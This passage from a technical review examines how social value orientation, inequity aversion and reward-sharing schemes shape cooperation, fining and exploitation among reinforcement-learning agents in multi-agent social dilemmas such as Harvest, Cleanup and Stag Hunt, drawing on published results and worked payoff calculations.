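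The designer writes the rule for punishing, rather than leaving these agents to learn whether punishment increases their reward, and training adapts the rest of their behaviour to it. That makes the punishment more predictable than an envious agent's, but its fairness depends on how the rule identifies defection. Tang and colleagues define defection by harm to the punisher, which can differ from harm to the group. They have not tested the method in Harvest, but there a neighbour that eats the apple an agent was about to reach would look like a defector even if the cluster was dense. The rule might miss a neighbour that strips a distant cluster, because the network learns from the agent's reward at the time of the action and the damage comes later.

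## Choosing social value orientations for a population

An envious agent stops gaining from others' losses once it has caught up with them. An agent with a social value orientation (SVO) instead has a fixed target angle. A designer training a population has to choose the average angle and how far individual agents differ from it.

### What the angles mean

Madhushani and colleagues trace SVO to research on people. Donald Griesinger and James Livingston published a model of motivation in experimental games in 1973. In 1988, Wim Liebrand and Charles McClintock published the ring measure, a computerised procedure for assessing a person's orientation. Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published further work on measurement in 2011. The ring is a graph with a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's outcome on the vertical one. A single angle on this graph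 can describe how the person trades one outcome against the other.

Suppose someone chooses between option A, which gives each of two people 8, and option B, which gives the chooser 7 and the other person 2. A selfish person (0°) picks A because 8 is more than 7. A prosocial person (45°) compares the totals, 16 and 9, and also picks A. So does an altruistic person (90°), who looks only at what the other gets. A competitive person at −45° compares their leads over the other, 0 and 5, and picks B. At −15°, the competitive angle that Madhushani and colleagues used, a person values a unit of their own outcome nearly four times as much as a unit of the other's loss, but still picks B because giving up 1 takes 6 from the other.

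### Raising the average angle

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing groups of five at random for each episode. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing each agent's angle from a normal distribution. They used five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each combination. The table shows the average results at the end of training.

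| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
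| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations with higher average angles generally earned higher returns. In Cleanup, populations averaging 45° or less earned almost nothing. One likely reason is that, under McKee and colleagues' angle penalty, an agent with a 45° target meets it when everyone earns the same, even if that is almost nothing. The penalty then gives the agent no incentive to clean.

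These totals appear to be the summed returns of all 30 agents, because only that interpretation fits the median returns that McKee and colleagues report. The mixed populations in HarvestPatch average about 800, or 27 per agent, which is close to their average median return of 27.8. If the totals do cover all 30 agents, the −9.9 for selfish populations in Cleanup is a loss of about 1.7 for each group of five. That would mean one hit every 31 episodes if nobody ate, compared with one every five if −9.9 were the total for a single group.

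### Givers and takers

The uniform altruists produced the most reward in HarvestPatch, but most of them got very little of it. A population would score about 0.29 for equality if three in ten agents split all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. McKee and colleagues explain that when every agent wants the others to have the reward, some have to accept it. Most of the altruists supported the group, while a few specialised in eating.

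The formula shows why this arrangement lasts. An agent with a 90° target meets it only by having nothing while the others have something. If five such agents in HarvestPatch eat equally, each has an observed angle of 45° and loses about 0.16 per step, so the group loses about 0.79. If one of them eats everything, it loses 0.31 per step and the other four lose nothing. The eater's penalty cannot rise any further, so every extra apple adds 1 to its transformed reward.

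The givers may have little reason to start eating. Suppose the taker's smoothed reward stays at 10 and everyone else's is 0. If a giver eats one apple, its later penalties add up to about 0.8 with a decay factor of 0.9, and about 1.6 with a decay factor of 0.95. With a factor of 0.95, the penalties exceed the reward from the apple, so eating lowers the giver's transformed reward.

These roles are a poor fit for groups that change every episode. If nine of the 30 agents are takers, about one random group in seven will have no takers. McKee and colleagues found that such specialists kept their roles even when the group around them changed completely, and they regard this as a failure to learn a general policy.

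Fixed groups can split in the same way. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five in Cleanup on their own reward plus a bonus for the others' average earnings. The groups produced 1,530 apples, more than with any other reward in the study, but the poorest agent earned nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Groups trained with a linear SVO term in the reward also split into eaters and cleaners.

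Caring for others can therefore leave agents with an incentive to take apples even when it removes the incentive to fight over them. An agent that eats an apple another could have eaten still harms the other agent, measured in game reward, even if training has made the other agent indifferent to the loss. A designer who looked only for fines would miss this harm and think the group was peaceful.

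### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei and colleagues avoided most of this splitting in pairs by adding a preference for fairness. Their agents train on a combined score of both agents' expected future rewards. In the best setting for Cleanup, the other agent's reward has a weight of 0.7 and the agent's own has 0.3, which corresponds to an SVO of about 67°. The formula also favours equal outcomes:

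score = (0.3 × own^0.2 + 0.7 × other's^0.2)^5

Suppose two agents divide 10 units of reward. A linear score with the same weights would be 7 if the other agent got everything and 5 if they split it equally, so the agent would do best by giving everything away. With the fairness formula, an equal split still scores 5, but giving everything away scores only 1.7 and keeping everything scores 0.02.

Wei and colleagues tested this in their harder version of Cleanup. In nine of ten runs, both agents in the fairness pairs cleaned regularly. When pairs were trained on the average of their two rewards, equivalent to a linear SVO of 45°, one agent cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs. The fairness pairs earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs trained on the average and 0.12 for selfish pairs. The fairness pairs did less well in the normal version of Cleanup, where both agents cleaned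 in six of ten runs.

Wei and colleagues also found that pairs cleaned more as the weight on the other agent's reward rose from 0.1 to 0.9 (roughly 6° to 84°). But at the most altruistic settings, the pairs divided both the cleaning and the reward much less equally, even with the fairness term. An average angle close to 90° is therefore risky in small groups as well as large populations.

This formula also suits a designer worried about harm because, unlike inequity aversion, it includes no envy. A loss to the other agent always lowers the score, whoever is ahead. The agent therefore has a reason to share more equally, but never to give up reward just to reduce the other's. Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

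### Does spread help?

McKee and colleagues argue that mixed populations learn more general policies than uniform ones, because each agent meets a wider variety of partners. Their evidence is median return, which stays low if a few agents take most of the reward. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant.

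However, the two sets of populations also had different average angles. Two-thirds of the uniform populations were at 0° or 45°, where Cleanup populations earned almost nothing whether or not their angles varied. None was at 60° or 75°, the averages at which the mixed populations did best. So the comparison cannot show whether the mixed populations earned 1,939 in Cleanup because their angles varied or because they averaged 75°.

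The mixed and uniform populations have only one average angle in common, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, but the standard deviation among the mixed populations was 236. In Cleanup, both earned close to zero. Among the mixed populations, McKee and colleagues found that more spread slightly increased the median return in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but they found no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup. The evidence for raising the average is so far much stronger than the evidence for adding spread. Testing a few uniform populations at 75° would help to separate the effects of average and spread.

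The mixtures were also fairly narrow. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about 95% of agents would be between 60° and 90°, so these populations combined strong altruists with somewhat weaker ones. They contained no competitive agents and hardly any selfish ones.

Varying the angles across a population can also bring back some envy under the angle penalty. At 60°, an agent begins to gain from others' losses when the others' average reward is 1.7 times its own, compared with 3.7 times at 75°. With the widest spread that McKee and colleagues used, an agent two standard deviations below a mean of 75° would be at about 52°, where this begins at 1.3 times. A designer who adds spread should check how the agents with the lowest angles behave, as well as the group's average.

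### What McKee and colleagues show about harm

Apart from the early fining by selfish agents, McKee and colleagues do not report how often agents at each angle fined others. The higher returns of altruistic populations could come entirely from better harvesting or more cleaning, so the study's evidence about harm is indirect.

The closest measure is abstention, the score for sparing endangered apples in HarvestPatch. McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from one successful mixed population with a mean angle of 75°. Abstention rose by 0.0065 for each additional degree, so an agent at 82° would score about 0.1 higher than one at 67°. Agents with higher angles also kept further from others, so several agents were less likely to strip the same patch.

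In a similar test in Cleanup, agents with higher angles cleaned more and were more willing to leave for the river while apples were still in view. These results suggest that a higher angle reduces one kind of instrumental harm, the destruction of patches. But they come from one population per game, chosen at random from those that had done well, and nearly all the agents were strongly altruistic. We can infer little from them about how a population at 30° would treat the last apple, and nothing about gratuitous fining.

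### The orange mushroom

Madhushani and colleagues included a negative SVO angle in their population. They trained five agents together in Externality Mushrooms, with linear SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°. A red mushroom benefits only the agent that eats it, a green one benefits everyone, and a blue one benefits everyone except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and can destroy red mushrooms.

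Agents with high angles tended to eat green and blue mushrooms. Those with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and some orange ones, which Madhushani and colleagues call "spiteful". Among these SVO experiments, this is the most direct evidence that a reward transformation can produce spite. Eating an orange mushroom immediately reduces the eater's reward and damages red mushrooms across the map, so the agent cannot target anyone who has behaved badly. Punishment is therefore an unlikely explanation, whereas spite would follow from the formula at −15°.

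Madhushani and colleagues tested this in only one game, with three random seeds, and plotted the mushrooms that each agent ate without giving the numbers. Their description also groups low angles with negative ones. If the agent at 0° ate orange mushrooms too, spite can't explain that, because its reward doesn't depend on what others lose. Random exploration might explain it. The agent might also benefit indirectly, because when red mushrooms are scarce, other agents may turn to green and blue ones, which also reward the agent that ate the orange one.

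A designer could tell these explanations apart by comparing the agent at −15° with the agent at 0° and with agents trained on game reward alone. A spiteful agent should eat more orange mushrooms than the others, especially when there are many red mushrooms to destroy.

### Selfish newcomers

A population that does little harm may still be easy to exploit. Madhushani and colleagues tested this by training a new selfish agent against a mixed population with fixed policies. They used two-player games in which agents collect cooperative or defecting resources and then receive payoffs based on what they hold. The population had four agents, with social value orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°.

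In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The newcomer learned to defect whatever its partner did. This was the best response because each member of the population had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of its partner's behaviour, so none of them rewarded the newcomer for cooperating or punished it for defecting.

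The mixed population worked better in Stag Hunt, where two cooperators get 4 each, a defector always gets 2, and a cooperator paired with a defector gets nothing. Newcomers trained against the mixed population tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while those trained against selfish agents always defected. Training with varied partners can therefore teach an agent to respond to how each partner behaves, but it does not create an incentive to cooperate in a game that lacks one.

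A high average angle gives the population's own members less reason to harm others, but unlike the envious agent that polices Harvest, it does not stop a selfish agent that joins later from gaining by harming others or free riding. A designer who controls every agent may not need deterrence, but one who expects selfish newcomers needs a way to make defecting worse for them. Wei and colleagues' observation about free riders suggests that altruistic agents may not provide this deterrence on their own.

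### A few competitive members

Madhushani and colleagues included exactly one competitive agent in each mixed population. The agents spent half their training playing with copies of themselves, so the competitive agent learned much of its behavior in groups where everyone was competitive. None of their games had the 1-and-50 fining beam. McKee and colleagues' games did, but they used no negative angles. For now, we can therefore only calculate how a competitive minority would affect a population with that beam.

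Random grouping spreads a small minority across many groups. In a population of 30 divided into groups of five, a single competitive agent appears in one of every six groups. If three agents are competitive, a tenth of the population, 43% of groups contain at least one of them, and if six are, 70% do.

Each of those agents could do a lot of damage, because linear SVO at −15° rewards them for every hit, and each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51. If the return of 1,939 in Cleanup is the total for 30 agents, a group of five earned about 323, so seven hits would cancel that. In HarvestPatch, four hits would be enough at a mean of 75°. A competitive agent might learn to fire less if others fired back, since each hit it took would lower its transformed reward by about 48.

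Altruists have less incentive than selfish agents to retaliate against a competitive agent. In a group of five, an agent at 75° loses about 12.3 in transformed reward by fining the competitive agent, because it also values that agent's reward, while a selfish agent loses only 1. The altruist gains overall only if the fine prevents more than about one later hit on someone else, whereas the selfish agent gains if the fine reduces the expected number of later hits on itself by more than 0.02. A population of altruists could therefore harm its own members the least but also be the least able to stop a competitive agent.

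These figures depend on agents being able to learn the later effects of a fine, which is hard when groups keep changing. A designer should add one competitive agent to a trained population, then three, and log who fires at whom before assuming that the others will contain them.

### Who fires in a mixed population?

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) counted how often each agent fired in Harvest, in groups where agents cared about different numbers of others. They connected the agents in a network and added certain neighbours' rewards to each agent's own, at full weight. An agent that adds nobody else's rewards is selfish, and in a group of five, one that adds all four others' rewards is equivalent to an agent with a linear SVO of 76°.

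One of their networks is shaped like a house, with three agents forming a triangle. In one experiment, each agent in the triangle valued the rewards of the other two, while the two agents outside it trained only on their own rewards. The outsiders fired more throughout training and collected more apples. This fits the weights, because a selfish agent loses only 1 by hitting anyone, whereas an agent in the triangle loses 51 in transformed reward by hitting a partner.

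Caring about more agents did not always mean firing less. In another experiment, agents valued the rewards of everyone they were connected to. The two best-connected agents in the house network had firing scores of about 20 late in training, compared with 5, 6 and 18 for the others. In most of the five-agent networks, at least one of the best-connected agents was among the top two shooters in every run, and the best-connected agents often collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca conclude that these agents were punishing over-eaters to protect the agents they cared about.

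The count of shots alone cannot establish that. Gao and Ventresca did not report whom each agent hit or what the target had just done. In a network where one agent is connected to everyone, every hit it makes lowers its transformed reward by 51. Agents in the selfish baseline each collected about 48 apples per episode, so a hit would have to save more apples than one of those agents normally ate to make up for the loss. In the house network, each of the two best-connected agents had one agent it did not care about and could hit at a loss of only 1. Each may have been driving that agent away from food, which would help the agents it did care about without punishing over-eating.

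Agents also fired very little late in training. For two of the three kinds of preference, the axis on Gao and Ventresca's plots ends at 0.15. If this means shots per episode, even the most aggressive agents fired less than once every six episodes, and a few exploratory shots could account for much of the difference between agents. Gao and Ventresca ran each experiment with five random seeds.

In a star-shaped network, the central agent valued everyone's reward, but each of the four outer agents valued only its own and the central agent's. In three of five runs, the central agent fired least and the outer agents fired at one another to compete for apples. Gao and Ventresca report that this led to the lowest collective return of any network. A designer therefore has to check how much each agent values every other agent, because a group average can hide pairs of agents that place no value on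 each other's rewards.

Even a uniform population can develop targeted aggression if its members face different conditions. In Demir and colleagues' Harvest, low earners appeared to aim at high earners, though both had the same 45° target. When they made the same three changes to the angle penalty as to inequity aversion, high earners no longer spent more time out of play than low earners. Rescaling also keeps the observed angle between 0° and 90°, which removes the ambiguity that negative rewards cause.

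## Mixing and sharing rewards

Under reward mixing, an agent gives others' reward a positive weight whether it is ahead or behind, so it has no envy to act on. A designer still has to decide how much of the others' reward to add, whose to add, and whether to fix the share or let the agents learn or trade it.

### One caring agent in a pair

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what a designer can achieve by changing only one of two learners. In a Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely forage alone. In their experiments, hunting together gave each player a reward of 2, and foraging gave 1 whatever the other player did. Hunting alone gave a lower reward, which they varied.

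Suppose hunting alone gives −2. A selfish player should then hunt only if it thinks the chance of its partner hunting is above 3/4. If both players start with estimates below that, they both forage, see each other forage, and become even less confident that the other will hunt.

If one player instead trains on an equal mix of both players' rewards, it gets −0.5 whenever one of them hunts and the other forages, which is the average of the hunter's −2 and the forager's 1. Hunting alone therefore gives it −0.5 instead of −2, and foraging while its partner hunts gives it −0.5 instead of 1. The confidence it needs that its partner will hunt before it hunts too drops from 3/4 to 3/8. It therefore hunts in many cases where a selfish player would not, and its partner learns that hunting earns more reward.

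Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the more either player shares, the wider the range of starting beliefs from which the pair learns to hunt together. If one player shares enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable result, but in this example that requires a share of 1, which means the player ignores its own reward.

They advise against going that far. With a share of at most 0.5, an agent gives up reward only if the group's total reward doesn't fall. With a share of 0.8, it would give up almost 4 units of reward to bring its partner 1.

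In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations, pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two. The prosocial agent itself also earned more, because both players prefer hunting together to foraging. They measured which outcome the agents settled on and what the agents earned, but not harm. An agent can harm its partner in this game only by staying away from the hunt, which lowers the partner's payoff by 4 in the example.

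### The smallest share that removes a dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, confidence that the partner will cooperate isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Players also have to give away at least a quarter of their reward. The table shows the reward a player trains on when both give away the same share.

| Share given away | Both cooperate | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
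|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1 |

At 0.1, the player still gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. At 0.25 it gets the same from either choice, and above 0.25 it gets more by cooperating, again whatever the other player does.

Apt and Schäfer (2014), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measured the same thing on a different scale. They add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which some outcome that is best for the group becomes stable, meaning no player gains by changing its choice alone. If the multiple is *a*, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6*a* by cooperating and 4 + 4*a* by defecting. These are equal when *a* is 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. The player then weights its own payoff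 by 1.5 and the other's by 0.5, the same ratio as keeping three-quarters and giving away a quarter.

In simple contribution games, the selfishness level is a player's loss from cooperating divided by the whole group's gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1/2. Suppose that in a five-player game, each contributed unit gives 0.6 to every player, including the contributor. A player who contributes one unit loses 0.4 and the group gains 2, so the selfishness level is 0.2. In terms of shares, each player must give away 40% of its reward, or 10% to each of the others.

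Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) applied the measure to sequential dilemmas in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*. In these dilemmas the choices are policies, so a designer has to estimate the gains and losses from training runs. Suppose an agent in Cleanup eats 60 fewer apples when it cleans regularly, while the other four together eat 240 more. The group gains 180, so the selfishness level is 1/3, and each agent has to give away half its reward. If the other four actually gain fewer than 240 apples, giving away half will not be enough to make cleaning worthwhile.

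A Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of zero because hunting together is already stable without sharing. Selfish learners still often fail to reach that outcome, and in the example above, sharing half the reward halved how confident an agent needed to be that its partner would hunt the stag too. A designer can therefore use the minimum share to work out when agents have no reason to leave a good outcome, but not to predict whether they will reach it.

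Sharing just over a quarter of rewards does not remove every incentive to harm, since agents will still take an apple whenever the victim loses less than about three times what the taker gains. A designer who wants to prevent a particular harm should calculate the share from the victim's loss and the taker's gain.

### Whose reward counts

With more than two agents, a designer can add either the sum or the average of everyone's rewards to each agent's own reward. The average restrains each agent less as the group grows.

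A prosocial agent's effect also depends on its position in the network. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network and had each choose a single action to play in the Stag Hunt with all its neighbours. Making only the central agent prosocial could greatly improve the outcome in a star-shaped network, but in a fully connected network even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

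Prosocial agents could be just as ineffective in a "weak-link" game, where each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. If four players choose 5 and one chooses 0, the group produces nothing and the four waste their effort. A prosocial agent can't fix this by trying harder, because only the player with the lowest effort can raise the group's result.

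Sharing rewards only within a team ignores harm to outsiders and can even make harming them more attractive. Suppose three agents each train on the sum of their three rewards, and one of them hits an outsider with the fining beam. The outsider flees, and each team member eats one of the three apples left behind. A selfish shooter would gain nothing overall, because it loses 1 by firing and gains 1 from its apple. The team member gains 2, because it also counts its partners' apples. The outsider loses 53, and the five agents together lose 51.

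Any weight on outsiders above 2/53, or about 0.04, would make this shot unprofitable because the fine is so large. A weight of 0.04 would do almost nothing to stop the team from taking apples one at a time. Sharing food would require a much larger weight, since each apple taken is worth 1 to the team and the outsider's loss subtracts only 0.04.

Agents can share rewards without belonging to a permanent team. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Bowen Baker (2020) randomised the weights that agents placed on one another's rewards during training and left the agents uncertain about these weights. The agents learned to reciprocate and to form teams. Randomising the weights keeps an agent from learning that a particular neighbour never matters. It doesn't guarantee good treatment for an agent that ends up outside a team, so a designer should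 test how team members treat outsiders as well as each other.

### Learning or trading the share

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets agents learn how to share rewards. It measures the problem by the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss in the worst stable outcome divided by its total loss in the best possible outcome. Suppose players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each serve 5 years minus one year per point. They serve 8 years in total if both defect and 4 if both cooperate, so the price of anarchy is 2. Once both share more than a quarter of their rewards, cooperation is the only stable outcome and the price of anarchy falls to 1.

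Agents can't calculate this for a complex game, so each estimates a local version from its own learning. Each agent starts out selfish, then makes a small random change to how it divides its reward among the group and keeps the new division for a random number of training steps. If its transformed loss rises over that time, it adjusts the division in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it keeps the new division. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that does well in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas.

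An agent can choose who gets a share of its reward, but it can't choose to receive a share of another agent's. Giving away part of its reward gives the recipient a reason not to harm it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if player A gives away more than a third of its reward and player B gives nothing, B no longer gains by defecting, because it would lose more through its share of A's reward than it would gain directly. A still has no stake in B's reward and does better by defecting, so both players have to share before both are safe from defection.

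Gemp and colleagues require every share to be zero or more so that agents don't learn incentives to work against each other. This means no agent is rewarded directly for another's loss, but an agent can still value one neighbour much less than another. In one of their examples, agent 1 trains on 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of agent 2's and 0.5 of agent 3's. If losses were counted in apples, agent 1 would take one from agent 2 if agent 2 lost fewer than three as a result, but from agent 3 only if agent 3 lost fewer than 1.8.

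A penalty also discourages agents from giving away so much that they become indifferent to their own reward. It grows with the logarithm of one over the share an agent keeps, so it is small for an agent that keeps three-quarters and increases without limit as that share approaches zero.

Gemp and colleagues report that D3C improved results for both individual agents and the group in a traffic network, a Prisoner's Dilemma and several multi-agent learning games. These gains in efficiency and return don't show that agents harmed each other less. Because a victim changes how it divides its rewards when its losses rise, it would be useful to test whether an agent can get others to hand over larger shares by harming them first.

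Agents can also give each other rewards in return for specific behaviour. In Cleanup, an agent that eats can give part of its reward to one that cleans. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) points out that such gifts often exist only in the training signal. The cleaner then learns as if it had received the gift, but ends the episode without having eaten.

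### Agents that give too much

Sharing all rewards equally removes the conflict between agents, but it also makes each agent indifferent to who collects the apples. An agent that becomes good at cleaning then has no incentive to stop and collect apples itself. Kim and Sycara saw this in a four-agent version of Cleanup in which two agents started near the waste and two near the orchard. When all four trained on the collective return, one agent from the orchard side monopolised the apples and one from the river side mostly cleaned. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.56, slightly less equal than the 0.52 for selfish agents.

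McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists divided into givers and takers for a related reason. In both cases the group can look successful while some members earn almost nothing. A designer who finds such a split can lower the share, keeping it above the minimum needed for cooperation, or add a preference for fairness.

Generous agents are also easy to exploit. In the table above, an agent that gives away 0.4 gets 1.6 for cooperating against a defector and 1 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating. If its partner is selfish, the generous agent gets a game reward of 0 each round while the partner gets 4. A single caring agent helped in the Stag Hunt because its partner's best response was to hunt too, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the partner's best response to cooperation is to defect.

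If the game allows fines, the generous agent could use them to deter its partner, but like an altruist it also counts its partner's loss. With a share of 0.25, a fine is worthwhile only if it brings more than 13.25 in later transformed reward, compared with 1 for a selfish agent.

An agent can also respond to defection by withdrawing cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich built agents that learn a cooperative policy from everyone's combined rewards but, according to Mohamed and colleagues, follow it only when their partner cooperates. This protects the agent from endless exploitation without making it value its partner's loss, but it works only if the agent can recognise defection.

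### Sharing without seeing others' rewards

In the methods described so far, each agent knows exactly what the others earn. Mohamed and colleagues remove this information in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same predictor to other agents' observations and actions to estimate their rewards. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 will estimate that a neighbour who eats one also receives 1.

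They compared three social preferences in the same games. Benevolence adds a multiple of the others' average smoothed reward to an agent's own reward. The other two are SVO and inequity aversion. The agents could use their estimates in either of two ways:

- They could add the social preference to the reward, as in earlier studies.
- They could keep the reward unchanged and alter the learning update. Learning normally strengthens an action if things went better than expected for the agent. Here it also depends on how things went for the others.

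The table shows average returns for groups of five agents in Cleanup and seven in Commons Harvest, over eight runs that Mohamed and colleagues had not used for tuning. "Look-ahead" means agents also count the future rewards they expect others to receive.

| Training | Cleanup: group | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
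| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| SVO, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| SVO, estimates in the update | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

Agents can cooperate without knowing others' exact rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards and looked ahead produced almost as much as benevolent agents that knew the true rewards, and no agent went without food. The estimates alone don't explain this, because agents that used estimates to add benevolence or SVO to their reward still split into some that ate and others that cleaned.

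When Mohamed and colleagues moved inequity aversion into the update, it worked poorly, with a return of 590 in Cleanup. They explain that a lead then only changes how much weight an agent gives to each agent's results. It doesn't reduce the leading agent's reward, so that agent has no direct reason to give up its lead.

The group total can be misleading in Commons Harvest. With true rewards, benevolent agents together earned three times as much as selfish agents, but one agent ate about 560 of the 657 apples. The poorest benevolent agent did far worse than the poorest selfish one. SVO agents with true rewards waited longest to eat their apples, doing so at step 349 on average, compared with step 46 for selfish agents.

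Some of the improvement in this game may not come from concern for others. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents on a version of SVO at 0°, which increases the weight on an agent's own reward and gives no weight to anyone else's. These agents earned 302 as a group, more than selfish agents did, and their poorest member earned 31, the highest minimum in the game. Tests of a reward transformation should include a control like this, because changing the size of a reward can itself change what agents learn.

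### Beam fights without envy

Mohamed and colleagues did not publish a count of beam hits in Commons Harvest. They inferred fighting from returns far below zero, which only the beam can produce. Envy could explain the fights in inequity-averse groups with true rewards, but benevolent groups had an average return almost as low, −1,604 (95% interval ±4,721), when agents added benevolence to the reward using estimates without look-ahead. That average and interval would result if seven runs ended near 390 and one near −15,600. The poorest agent's average of −522 ± 1,235 fits the same pattern, with seven runs near zero and one near −4,200. If the runs did split this way, agents in the bad run hit one another about 300 times per episode.

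Benevolence can't make such hits rewarding by itself, because it puts a positive weight on the target's reward. Bad reward estimates are a more likely cause. In this game, the reward predictor relied on visual features the agent had learned for choosing actions, and Mohamed and colleagues found that the beam's large penalty dominated what the predictor learned. An agent that misjudges who has just lost 50 may learn to fire even though its true preferences are against firing. Learning could also have failed for some other reason. Comparing predicted and actual losses after each hit would help distinguish these explanations.

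When agents estimate the rewards that the weights multiply, checking the signs of the weights isn't enough to choose a reward transformation. A designer should also run many seeds and look for even one with a disastrous result.

### Why inequity aversion fails in a small window

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used estimates and look-ahead collected no apples when they saw only a 15-by-15 window instead of the whole map. Agents with memory collected about 400, far fewer than the 1,353 that groups had produced with a full view.

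The estimates of past rewards were not the problem. Their correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. Mohamed and colleagues then tested the look-ahead separately, in agents without memory:

| Rewards used | With look-ahead | Without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0 | 111 |
| True rewards | 0 | 573 |

Removing the look-ahead helped in both cases, and adding it to agents with perfect information about past rewards ended their cooperation. The two agents in the bottom row used different settings, so the gap between 0 and 573 may overstate the effect.

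To look ahead, an agent estimates another agent's future reward from what the other can see. If the other agent's small window shows only a dirty river while the first agent sees ripe apples, the first concludes that it is far ahead, even though both have eaten equally. If it is averse to being ahead, it stops eating to close the gap it wrongly inferred.

An agent that wrongly thinks it has less reward than others has a reason to fire at them, so this error could lead to harm. Mohamed and colleagues reported a result consistent with this in Commons Harvest. When they trained agents with memory for a longer period, the agents in one inequity-averse version with look-ahead ended up firing beams at each other.

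Benevolence in the learning update held up much better. Benevolent agents without memory produced about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, as many as with the full view, and those with memory produced 1,725. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents without memory produced 646, compared with 187 for selfish agents. Benevolence doesn't depend on who is ahead, so misjudging one neighbour's prospects weakens or strengthens the agent's concern but doesn't turn it into envy.

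### Sharing unpleasant work over time

Some games require a sacrifice that agents can't divide within an episode. In Escape Room, another of Mohamed and colleagues' games, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Pulling subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, and each agent at the door gains 10. The best total is 17, when three agents pull and two leave.

A group can cooperate perfectly while the same members bear all the losses. Benevolent and inequity-averse agents with true rewards reached the full 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and always lost 1. Selfish agents never learned to open the door.

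To spread the losses, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a running record of how everyone had done in past episodes. An agent that had been ahead gave less weight to its own gains. In inequity-averse groups using estimates, everyone took turns at the door, and the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode. The total fell to 13.1 because too many or too few agents often pulled the lever, as they had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

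This record gives an agent no reason to harm the others, since lowering their returns would only reduce the value of its own future gains. It is therefore a safer way to even out returns than penalizing an agent for earning less than the others.

An agent that judges others by its own experience can misjudge harm when agents value things differently. If it values an apple at 1 and takes one from a neighbour that values it at 2, it underestimates the harm by half. Mohamed and colleagues trained Cleanup groups in which two of the five agents valued apples at 2. Those two ate about as many apples as the rest, even in groups that knew everyone's true rewards. Since agents that knew the true rewards also ignored the difference, the experiment couldn't show whether the misjudgement leads to more harm.

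### Adding fairness to the mix

Wei and colleagues combined altruism with fairness, which produced more shared cleaning than altruism alone. In Harvest, pairs trained with this combination earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for pairs trained on the average reward and 0.49 for selfish pairs. The pairs trained with the combination ate apples at a nearly constant rate throughout the episode, while selfish pairs slowed down as they ran out. These results come from a single random seed.

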